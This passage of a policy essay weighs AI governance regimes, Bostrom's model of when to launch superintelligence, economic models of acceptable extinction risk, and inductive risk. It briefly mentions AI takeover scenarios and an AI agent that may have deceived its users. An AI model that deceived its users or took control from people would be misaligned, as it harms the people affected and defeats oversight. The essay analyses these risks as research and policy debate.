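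Even without an international regime, people in most countries live under AI rules they didn't choose. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026). Until the ban ended on 30 June, one government decided what the rest of the world could run, and users elsewhere had no way to remove the officials responsible. Most nations don't decide for themselves now, although opponents of a regime usually compare it with a world in which they do.

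People can agree that foreign decisions expose these countries to large risks, which is a factual question, and still disagree about whether that entitles them to a say, which is a value judgement. We don't normally give foreigners a vote on a country's laws just because the laws affect them, but we do expect a country to consult its neighbours before it builds a nuclear reactor on the border. The more dangerous AI is, the stronger the case for consulting other countries about it in the same way.

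Kratsios and Kabba could both quote Pettit's list of agents that shouldn't dominate a people. An American opponent of global governance fears the international agency on the list, while Kabba fears the other states and the corporations. Pettit assumes that separate states will continue, because no state will give up its power alone, but he leaves open whether a world state might serve his ideal better. Wood, in *Republican International Relations*, goes further and argues that non-domination requires people to work towards a global state, because relying on countries to check one another is morally and practically inadequate. Someone who held the same value but expected a global state to escape all control would reach the opposite conclusion, and that disagreement is factual and largely about s.

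The word "sovereignty" also causes confusion because people use it in different senses. A country that bought excellent AI from an American company could be sovereign in Kratsios's sense but have none of the influence over its training that Kabba was asking for. *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, describes Emmanuel Macron offering another version at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. He said that nobody wants to be a vassal of the great powers, and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open model together. This would reduce their dependence on American and Chinese companies, but it wouldn't protect them from an accident in someone else's laboratory.

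### An effective, limited and revocable regime

One can test how much of an objection rests on facts by asking the objector to suppose that a regime reduces the risk of catastrophe as intended, that its inspectors look only at very large data centres, and that its members can end it. For each objection, the table gives the beliefs that would lead someone to drop it and the values that would lead her to keep it.

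| Objection | She would drop it if she had believed that | She would keep it if she thinks that |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on building and running AI | the limits would be broad or do no good | nobody may forbid a computation before it has harmed someone |
| Surveillance | inspectors would watch ordinary people or misuse what they saw | inspecting private work is wrong in itself |
| Unchecked power | nobody could restrain or dissolve the regime | no world body should have such power, even with checks |
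| Self-determination as a means | nations would make better rules | (no value keeps it alive, so she must have another reason) |
| Self-determination as an end | the regime would bind a people without its consent | a people shouldn't hand such decisions to outsiders even by consent |

Belrose's tyranny argument fails under this supposition, because a regime that its members can end, with powers limited to large data centres, would add little or no risk of permanent tyranny. If she also accepted that the regime made AI safer, none of the reasons she gave in 2023 for thinking a successful pause harmful would still apply. Most of her opposition therefore rests on factual claims. Trump's objection would probably still apply, but not because of liberty. He said he didn't want to stifle the growth of AI, and even a limited regime might do that.

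An objector may answer that she would accept such a regime but that nobody can build one. This is a serious reply because the three conditions conflict. If any member can leave overnight, the regime is easy to revoke, and joining it is itself an act of self-determination. But the regime might not be effective if a great power could leave so easily. Requiring two years' notice would help, but it would also bind members for two years to something they no longer want. Her disagreement with the regime's supporters is then a factual one about treaty design, even if she began by talking about freedom.

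It also matters who can revoke the regime. If the United States and China could end it whenever they liked and other countries couldn't, an American who cares about self-determination might be satisfied, but Kabba would presumably still object, since a few countries would still wield power over the rest. He might accept the same regime if his government had a vote. Even then, states would have to agree on which body should hold the vote. At the 2025 meeting, Russia's representative complained that Western states were overrepresented on the Security Council and questioned whether the Council should deal with AI in general.

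## How much the benefits of AI and future generations should count

Even an effective, limited and revocable regime might slow AI down, and people would then wait longer for whatever good the next models could do. Those lost benefits are part of K in the rule. Their size and timing are factual matters, but whose benefits count, and how much, is a question of values that affects L as well as K. Someone who cares about the people who might live in a thousand years will see extinction as a far greater loss than someone who cares only about people alive today.

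In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out when superintelligence should be built if only people alive today count. Under many assumptions, the answer is fairly soon. This shocked some of his admirers because he is best known for warning about human extinction.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people aren't safe without superintelligence either. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves greatly.

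In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence defeats ageing, he assumes that everyone would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

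which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the 1,400 becomes 60 and the limit falls to about 33%.

The general formula also allows for better lives. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and v₀ and v₁ are how good a year of life is before and after, launching is better when

x < 1 − (v₀ × m₁) / (v₁ × m₀)

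If life after the launch were twice as good, the two limits would rise to about 99% and 67%.

The size of the medical gain matters much more here than its timing. If the cures arrived ten years after the launch, the 97% would fall only to about 96%. So two people who both count only the living could still disagree widely about the tolerable risk if one expects a cure for ageing and the other expects better cancer drugs.

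In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the LessWrong forum, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to read the model as showing that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model shows only the conditions under which average life expectancy rises. It leaves out, for instance, who gets the extra years and the fact that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their lifespan.

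### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, because safety research may lower the risk in the meantime. Bostrom's second model starts with a risk p₀ and lowers it by a fixed fraction g each year. With r = −ln(1 − g), the best delay in years is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. The idea behind the formula is simple. In each year of waiting, about 2.5% of living people die of ordinary causes and miss the cure. Waiting is worthwhile only while the fall in the risk of extinction makes up for those deaths. The formula gives these delays for people with an average of 40 years left and 1,400 to gain:

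| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

These percentages are fractions of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a 50% risk to 45% in the first year. Waiting is usually pointless when progress is very slow, and it doesn't need to last long when progress is very fast. The delays are short partly because, under the model, it is best to launch while the risk is still high. If progress is 10% a year and waiting is worthwhile at all, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

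Bostrom also suggests that safety research may speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow down after they have solved the easier problems. He concludes that it is often best to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This advice depends on a forecast about when safety research will be most productive. Someone with the same values who thought the important work had to be done before the system was built would want to slow down earlier.

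What happens during the wait is also a factual question. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a lab that pauses is still exposed to danger from the systems it already has. In the paper's basic model, an extra month of waiting is worthwhile only if it removes more danger from later development than it adds during the pause. The paper also notes that the lab will have more computing power after waiting, so it may not resume at its old pace.

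Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy. He worries that a strictly enforced worldwide ban could become permanent, or that enforcing it could lead to totalitarian rule. But he thinks the United States and China might usefully suspend large training runs temporarily, with inspectors checking that the biggest centres are idle. So even his way of counting can favour a fairly strict international regime, provided it is short and comes late.

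Bostrom doesn't fully endorse that way of counting either. In the LessWrong discussion, he wrote that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight as part of a more complicated view, like one party in a parliament of moral theories.

### A ten-year delay, counted in lives

The case for delaying superintelligence can depend heavily on whether future people count. As an illustration, suppose that a ten-year delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and that superintelligence would have prevented every death in those ten years. At 170,000 deaths a day, that is about 620 million deaths. Lowering the risk by one percentage point saves, in expectation, 80 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive. If only living people count, the delay loses about 540 million more lives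 than it saves.

Now suppose that extinction would also prevent F future lives, and that each of them counts as much as a life today. The delay comes out ahead when

0.01 × (8 billion + F) > 620 million

which requires F to be more than about 54 billion. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, that many people would be born in about four centuries. One therefore needn't imagine trillions of people living among the stars to favour the delay. Someone who gave each future life a tenth of the weight would need 540 billion of them.

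Different facts could also reverse the result. If only living people count, the delay breaks even when it lowers the risk by about 7.8 percentage points. A reduction of one percentage point would be enough to break even if superintelligence would save only 80 million of the 620 million, about one in eight. A supporter and an opponent of the delay may therefore disagree about future people, safety research or medicine, and the swap test can show which of these disagreements matters.

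Ann's verdict is equally sensitive. She set L at 100 and K at 1, but if the regime were certain to cause this ten-year delay and she counted only living people, K would be about 7.8. She would then oppose the regime by 8.3 to 5. If she counted another 54 billion lives, she would consider extinction nearly eight times as bad and would again support the regime, by a wide margin.

### Whether possible people count

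On a person-affecting view, the only interests that count are those of people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Theron Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, gives the example of a button that would bring Eve into existence for 60 happy years, without helping or harming anyone else. If nobody presses it, nobody has grounds for complaint, because Eve never exists. On this view, extinction is terrible because of the people it kills, and the absence of later generations does not make it worse.

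Bostrom's version is slightly narrower, since he counts only people alive today. This may make little difference in practice, because a ten-year halt would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, almost nobody alive would have been born without the halt.

This also gives rise to the main objection to person-affecting views, the non-identity problem. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Derek Parfit imagines that Clare can conceive a child now who will have a disease and live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait. But conceiving now wouldn't be worse for the first child, who would otherwise never exist and whose life would probably be well worth living, so it is hard to explain on a narrow person-affecting view what is wrong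 with conceiving now. By the same reasoning, a reckless AI policy that left the people of 2200 with short, poor lives might harm none of them, because different people would have been born under a more careful policy.

The impersonal view avoids this problem by counting the lives of people who may or may not come to exist. Parfit argued for it by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. Matthew Rendall cites an estimate that killing everyone would be something like a million times worse.

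Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to technology in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people could delay technology by years or decades at most. Raising the chance of a billion-year future by one percentage point is worth 1% of that future, or ten million years. Bostrom concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. By that reasoning, the 620 million deaths in the ten-year example would hardly affect the answer.

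On the impersonal view, the main reason not to wait is that something else might destroy humanity first. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1% a year, launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of extinction, and safety research lowers that risk by 10% a year. Humanity then has the best chance of surviving if it waits about 29 years, when the risk at launch is about 0.9%. In Bostrom's person-affecting model, the best wait is 8 months, when the risk is 19%. But *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which weighs the same two dangers, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational even for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one.

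The usual objection to the impersonal view is that adding up lives can favour quantity over quality. As Kitcher (2000) explains in *Parfit's Puzzle*, if a world's value is the sum of whatever makes its people's lives worth living, then a world of ten billion excellent lives is worse than one with a vast enough number of lives barely worth living. One of Bostrom's defenders in the LessWrong discussion also complained that enormous numbers of possible people make everyone alive today count for almost nothing. Giving possible people less weight, or counting something other than the total, can reduce both problems, but then the 54 billion in the example no longer applies.

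Person-affecting views can also make tyranny look worse than extinction. Pummer notes that such a view doesn't simply ignore the welfare of merely possible people, and many of its supporters think it wrong to create someone whose life would be miserable. For them, lasting abuse is bad partly because generations would suffer under it, but extinction isn't made worse by preventing generations of happy people from existing. Someone with this view might well set T above L, as Carol did.

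Counting future people doesn't settle whether to delay AI either. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that even people who take a very long view shouldn't care only about existential risk, because other actions can also have large effects on the distant future. Two people who care about the year 3000 could disagree about halting AI development because one expects a halt to leave worse people in charge. That is a factual disagreement, though what makes a world that survives good is partly a question of values.

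### Factual replies to Bostrom

Several readers on LessWrong questioned Bostrom's numbers. One objection is that the paper doesn't estimate how likely people are to live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom does say that it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, since most would still expect to be alive. When pressed, he replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He gave no probability, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of longer lives should lengthen the delays.

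Another reader questioned whether everyone would get the treatment. If only 3,000 billionaires did, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Even if one person in ten lived for 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, the limit on the risk would fall from 97% to about 77%. If only one in a hundred did, it would fall to about 25%. How widely the cures would spread is a factual question, but whether it is fair to risk everyone's life for cures that only some would get is a question of values.

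Bostrom's model also treats failure as death. One reader worried that people who controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse. Bostrom, on the other hand, notes that superintelligence with unwanted goals wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of building it than of extinction. Both are forecasts of what failure would be like. Someone who put the chance of such servitude at even a few percent, and thought it much worse than death, would want a longer delay even if they didn't care about future generations.

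### Replies about values

The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's model of what is good for existing people leaves out most of what many of them want, such as for their children to have happy lives, for the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait but concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry, so the two might roughly cancel out. He conceded that a preference for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

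Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint in *Full speed ahead!*, a critical essay about Bostrom and Amodei. He thinks ordinary people would find it a crazy question to ask what chance of dying in an AI disaster they would accept in return for living to 1,000. A survey could test this prediction, but it would only show what people prefer. Bostrom could still reply that what people prefer isn't the same as what would be good for them.

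A reader reran Bostrom's model to test how much a little concern for future generations would change its results. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay for a purely selfish person is 8 months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy for future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live for 1,008. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's corresponding table grew by at least four years. This is a crude way to represent altruism, but it shows that someone can want a substantial delay without accepting the full impersonal view.

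A harsher critic, who writes as habryka, compared the person-affecting stance to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to stay alive. He pointed out that under this stance, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. He also asked readers to imagine that everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death. He expects almost any politician to call this a catastrophe, and someone who agrees doesn't care only about the living. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on their current citizens than on the distant future. Both could be right, since one can care about future people without caring about them as much as the living. Another reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

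People also disagree about whether delaying a cure harms those who die without it. In the same discussion, one reader called delayed medicine a forgone benefit, and another answered that if someone stopped the development of a cure for his cancer, he would consider himself harmed. They could agree on the 620 million deaths in the example and still disagree about how much those deaths should count against a government that imposed the delay.

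Kulveit and Häggström also accused the paper of inviting a "motte-and-bailey" argument, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a more modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that it should do so if only the well-being of existing people counts. They had some reason for concern, since Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) summed up the paper's message as "we should go for it" in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, though his next line mentioned that pausing might make sense at the very end.

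Häggström's last objection is about who should decide. He thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The paper doesn't discuss consent. Bostrom told Kulveit that one can analyse a choice without saying who should make it, much as a doctor can explain the risks of an operation and leave the decision to the patient. But a patient decides only for herself, whereas a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including people who would rather live out their remaining 40 years than take the risk.

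## How much risk of catastrophe is acceptable

Bostrom's 97% limit does not account for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Two people can agree on every probability and on whose lives count, and still disagree about whether to launch superintelligence because one is more willing to take risks.

### Risk aversion and the ceiling on utility

Economists describe attitudes to gambling with a utility function, a formula for how good life is at a given level of wealth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a standard one:

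u(C) = (C¹⁻ᶿ − 1) / (1 − θ)

C is a person's yearly consumption, in multiples of the minimum needed to survive. θ is her risk aversion, or how much more weight she gives to losses than to equal gains. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of C. Death has a utility of zero, and so does life at bare subsistence.

Suppose someone can bet on a coin toss, and tails would permanently halve her consumption. If her θ is 1, she should bet only if heads would at least double it. If her θ is 1.5, heads would have to almost triple it. If her θ is 2, no increase in consumption would be large enough to justify the bet.

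This is because, when θ is above 1, C¹⁻ᶿ shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so utility can never exceed 1/(θ − 1). With a θ of 2, this ceiling is 1, and someone at 10 times subsistence already has a utility of 0.9. Unlimited wealth would add only 0.1. With a θ of 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and a large enough gain in wealth can justify almost any risk.

Suppose everyone now consumes 10 times subsistence. A successful launch would raise that to 1,000 times subsistence, and a failed launch would kill everyone. The highest acceptable chance of failure is then 1 − u(10)/u(1,000).

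| θ | Utility now | Utility after success | Ceiling | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.32 | 23.14 | none | 86% |
| 1 | 2.30 | 6.91 | none | 67% |
| 1.5 | 1.37 | 1.94 | 2 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 1% |

If two people both put the risk at 20%, the one with a θ of 1 should launch and the one with a θ of 2 should refuse. Under the swap test, this counts as a disagreement about values. But both would refuse at 80% and launch at 5%, so θ is a crux for them only while the risk they agree on is between 10% and 67%. Safety research that lowered the risk to 5% would end the dispute without changing either person's θ.

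In the rule for weighing a regime, the size of L relative to K depends on θ. If the regime would permanently prevent the launch, K is the loss of everything a successful launch would have brought. Extinction is 1.5 times as bad as that loss if θ is 1, and about 10 times as bad if θ is 2.

The acceptable risk also depends on how well off people already are. With a θ of 2, someone at twice subsistence should accept a risk of about 50% to become a hundred times richer, while someone at 100 times subsistence should accept only about 1%.

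### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Growiec and Prettner build on a model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times an average person's annual consumption. Running the AI for another year therefore brings a gain of 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 6%, which is 1% of six years' consumption. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption to them. They should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

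With a θ of 1, that happens after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a θ of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% chance. But if the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss from using the AI (12%) exceeds the gain (10%) from the start, so nobody with a θ of 1 or more should use it at all. Jones says he made up both yearly risks. Still, a factual disagreement of one percentage point can matter as much here as the difference between a bold person and a cautious one.

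In Jones's second model, all the risk comes on the day people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for each of four benefits.

| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives of 200 years instead of 100 | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and lives of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

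Even infinite wealth hardly raises the risk that cautious people would accept, because they already have nearly all the well-being that money can provide. Longer lives raise it a great deal. Someone with a θ of 3 would refuse a 5% risk for any amount of money but accept a 25% risk for another century of life. So even if a supporter of the launch seems reckless to her, they might disagree mainly about how much AI will improve medicine.

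Jones's model allows for caution about consumption but, like Bostrom's, not about years of life. Someone cautious about both would want lower limits than those in the columns for longer lives.

### Growiec and Prettner's planner

Growiec and Prettner ask what a benevolent planner would choose on humanity's behalf. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year if AI doesn't take over. If it does, growth rises to between 5% and 40%, but the AI may kill everyone. They try values of θ from 0.7 to 2 and discount rates from 0.2% to 5% a year.

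In one version, extinction is certain to follow the takeover sooner or later. These are the numbers of years for which people would have to survive to make the takeover worthwhile, if growth rises to 30%:

| θ | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no date is late enough | 36 | 20 | 16 |
| 1 | 267 | 85 | 42 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 3,567 | 613 | 196 | 118 |
| 2 | 6,551 | 1,186 | 379 | 225 |

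A benevolent planner can agree to certain extinction because, at a discount rate of 3%, a year of life 196 years from now counts for less than 1/300 as much as a year of life today. People who reject the planner's choice may object more to the discount rate than to θ.

In another version, the AI either kills everyone immediately or never does. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 45% if θ is 1, 0.28% if θ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if θ is 2. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic. They conclude that with a θ above 1, the planner would probably forgo transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

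Growiec and Prettner's limits are far below Jones's, mostly because they assume that life is already much closer to the ceiling. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times subsistence, apparently because they use yearly income in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar. With a θ of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth more than 400 years' consumption, whereas Jones puts it at six. If people started at 10 times subsistence, the same formulas would raise the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 20%, and cut the 196 years to about 55. Growiec and Prettner call their results robust to a wide variety of parameter choices, but their tables don't vary the starting level of consumption. More cautious planners would still accept less risk, but the support for "almost completely safe" is much weaker than it appears.

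Someone who would accept a large risk of extinction to get AI may still support an expensive regime to reduce that risk. A planner with a θ of 1 would take a 45% chance of extinction if the only alternative was to give up the AI. The same planner would pay 87% of everyone's consumption, every year forever, to remove a 10% chance of extinction.

### Is θ a fact about people?

Economists estimate θ from how people work, save and invest, and Growiec and Prettner report that most estimates are above 1. These estimates are factual and better data could correct them, but it is less clear that we can use them to decide how much risk of extinction to accept. Growiec and Prettner call this use of θ "uncharted territory". In their formula, θ determines both how evenly people like to spread consumption over time and how much existential risk humanity will take, and the two may be largely unrelated.

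People who choose a pension also aren't risking everyone's life. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that a purely selfish person should treat her own death and human extinction alike, since both end her life. But someone who cares about her descendants can take some comfort in knowing they will outlive her, which she can't do if everyone dies. Her personal choices may therefore make her look more willing to risk extinction than she is. Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people feel the first is worse, which could justify a lower limit on acceptable risk.

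Even a perfect measurement of everyone's θ wouldn't settle what a government should do. One person may think that governments should take the risks their citizens would take, in which case the average θ matters a great deal. Another may think that anyone who gambles with other people's lives should be more careful than those people are themselves. They disagree about values, so studies of pensions can't resolve the disagreement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that one can multiply the probability of extinction by how bad it would be only after making explicit choices about values.

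Someone who says that humanity is risk-averse may be describing people or recommending caution. The discount rate is ambiguous in the same way. *The Paradox of Doom* finds that people who expect extinction should become more impatient, because they may not be around to enjoy what they save. Part of what looks like indifference to the future may therefore be an expectation of extinction.

### Ceilings and absolute limits

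Safety regulators often set a maximum risk before they weigh any benefits. In aviation, a failure that would destroy an airliner has to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, whose approach grew out of nuclear safety, treats a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death as the most that an industry should normally impose on a member of the public. Below that ceiling, companies still have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means weighing the risk against the cost and effort of reducing it further.

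A ceiling on risk stops a company from justifying any risk by promising enormous benefits. This matters most to people who distrust the company's forecasts. But a ceiling sometimes forbids a risk worth taking. A 1% limit would forbid launching a system that had a 2% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise cure ageing, even if every person alive wanted to take the chance.

Risk ceilings are also harder to apply to AI than to airliners. Engineers can test aircraft parts and learn from millions of flights, but there are no past AI takeovers to learn from. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that companies state the most risk they will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. It criticizes one company's framework for never doing so explicitly. The framework instead describes dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a weapon of mass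 destruction, so readers must guess how likely a disaster would have to be before the company stopped.

A ceiling on the risk of each launch doesn't limit the total risk. Ten launches with a 1% risk each add up to a risk of nearly 10%. To keep the world's total below a ceiling, someone would have to add up the risks from every company and country, which would require states to share at least some of their reporting.

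The precautionary principle is looser. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Someone who weighs costs and benefits can easily accept that. Stronger versions would forbid a technology until its developers had shown it to be safe. Sunstein has objected that these versions rule out every option, because regulation creates risks too. A defender can reply that extinction is irreversible, while a delay usually isn't. But if a halt could lead to permanent tyranny, as Belrose fears, it might also be irreversible, and the principle can't settle the matter without an estimate of s.

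Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, set a different kind of limit in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), writing that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Taken at face value, this means that no benefit could make up for losing control, so θ is irrelevant. It rules out even the best outcome in Growiec and Prettner's model, in which a well-meaning AI takes over and makes everyone rich. Someone who cared only about how well people live should welcome that outcome, but Altman and Brockman also care about who is in charge.

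OpenAI's statement doesn't specify how much risk of losing control of AI is acceptable. If no risk were acceptable, OpenAI would probably have to stop building smarter AI, but the statement calls it imperative to continue. OpenAI proposes that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing that they have enough safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be or who would check. Two people could endorse the statement and still disagree about whether "enough" safeguards must reduce the chance of losing control to 1% or to one in a million.

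### Consent to risks that others impose

A mountaineer may take a 1% chance of death that nobody else would have the right to impose on her. British safety policy reflects a similar distinction, tolerating ten times as much risk for workers in a dangerous industry as for members of the public, who haven't chosen to work there.

A strict rule against imposing risks without consent would forbid driving, so nobody applies one. We accept the risk from other drivers because each one poses little danger, most of us impose the same risk on others, and nearly everyone benefits from roads. A company that launches superintelligence might impose a large risk on billions of people who impose nothing comparable on it and who may not share the benefits. If someone who objects on these grounds would drop the objection if the risk were one in a billion, her objection depends partly on how dangerous she thinks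 AI is.

What would count as consent is also unclear. Häggström's solid majority of the world's population would still impose the risk on a minority that had voted against it. And the majority might not be cautious. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from faster growth, so they should be more willing to gamble. A world vote could therefore set poor countries that want to launch against rich ones that don't, even if everyone had the same θ and believed the same facts. A halt needs some justification too, since people dying of diseases that AI might cure haven't consented to wait.

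Growiec and Prettner expect that, in practice, a few political leaders or company heads will decide how much risk to accept, and think these leaders' careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. Competition may also push these leaders into gambles they would rather avoid. An international regime could give other governments a say, though a government that doesn't answer to its people can hardly consent on their behalf.

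Surveys give only a rough idea of how much risk the public would accept. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten want AI kept under human control. People can worry about a risk and still accept it, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

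According to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, which kills about 150 people a year. A yearly extinction risk of about one in 53 million would kill as many people on average. Even Growiec and Prettner's most cautious planner accepts too much risk by that standard. But the respondents didn't have to give anything up for safety, and they might answer differently if they had to choose between a small chance of extinction and another ten years without a cure for cancer.

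## Where facts and values cannot be cleanly separated

The Australians who want AI to be as safe as flying are expressing a value, but an engineer's seemingly factual claim that a particular model is that safe also involves a value judgment. She can't be certain, so she has to decide whether her evidence is good enough, and how good it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Facts and values also mix in words like "safe", in standards for how much cheating a treaty can tolerate, and when people find a factual claim easier to believe because they like what follows from it.

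### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner set out what philosophers now call the argument from inductive risk in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). It has four steps:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so she has to decide whether it is strong enough.
3. How strong it should be depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
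4. That is an ethical question, so she makes value judgements as part of her job.

Rudner thought we should demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough to set it off.

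Suppose wrongly approving an AI system would be N times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. To minimize expected harm, a regulator should approve the system only if the chance that it is safe is above N / (N + 1). Suppose also that two regulators agree this chance is 99.5%. One thinks a wrong approval would be 100 times as bad as a wrong rejection, so her threshold is about 99.0% and she calls the system safe. The other thinks it would be 1,000 times as bad, so his threshold is 99.9% and he says nobody has shown the system to be safe. The regulators disagree only about how much worse a wrong approval would be, even though they sound as if they disagree about the system.

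The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointing out that scientists also risk error long before they reach a conclusion, for example when they classify unclear data. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin counted different numbers of tumours. Calling every doubtful slide a tumour will tend to overstate the danger, and calling none of them tumours will tend to understate it. Researchers who read an AI agent's records face similar choices when they can't tell whether it deceived its users or made a mistake.

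In Douglas's view, values may help scientists decide how much evidence to ask for, but they are never evidence themselves, so scientists may not believe whatever suits their values. Her view still conflicts with the usual ideal of value-free science, which lets values influence which topics scientists study but keeps non-scientific values out of their assessment of the evidence (Hoyningen-Huene 2023, *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk*).

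### Jeffrey's reply

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Jeffrey added that scientists couldn't choose the right standard of proof anyway, because people use the same finding for different purposes. For example, someone about to give a polio vaccine to a child should want to be surer that the batch is free of live virus than someone about to give it to a pet.

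Rudner anticipated the first part of this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, so she still has to decide whether her evidence for that is good enough. This isn't very convincing, because a forecaster can be 90% confident of something without first investigating her own confidence and accepting a conclusion about it.

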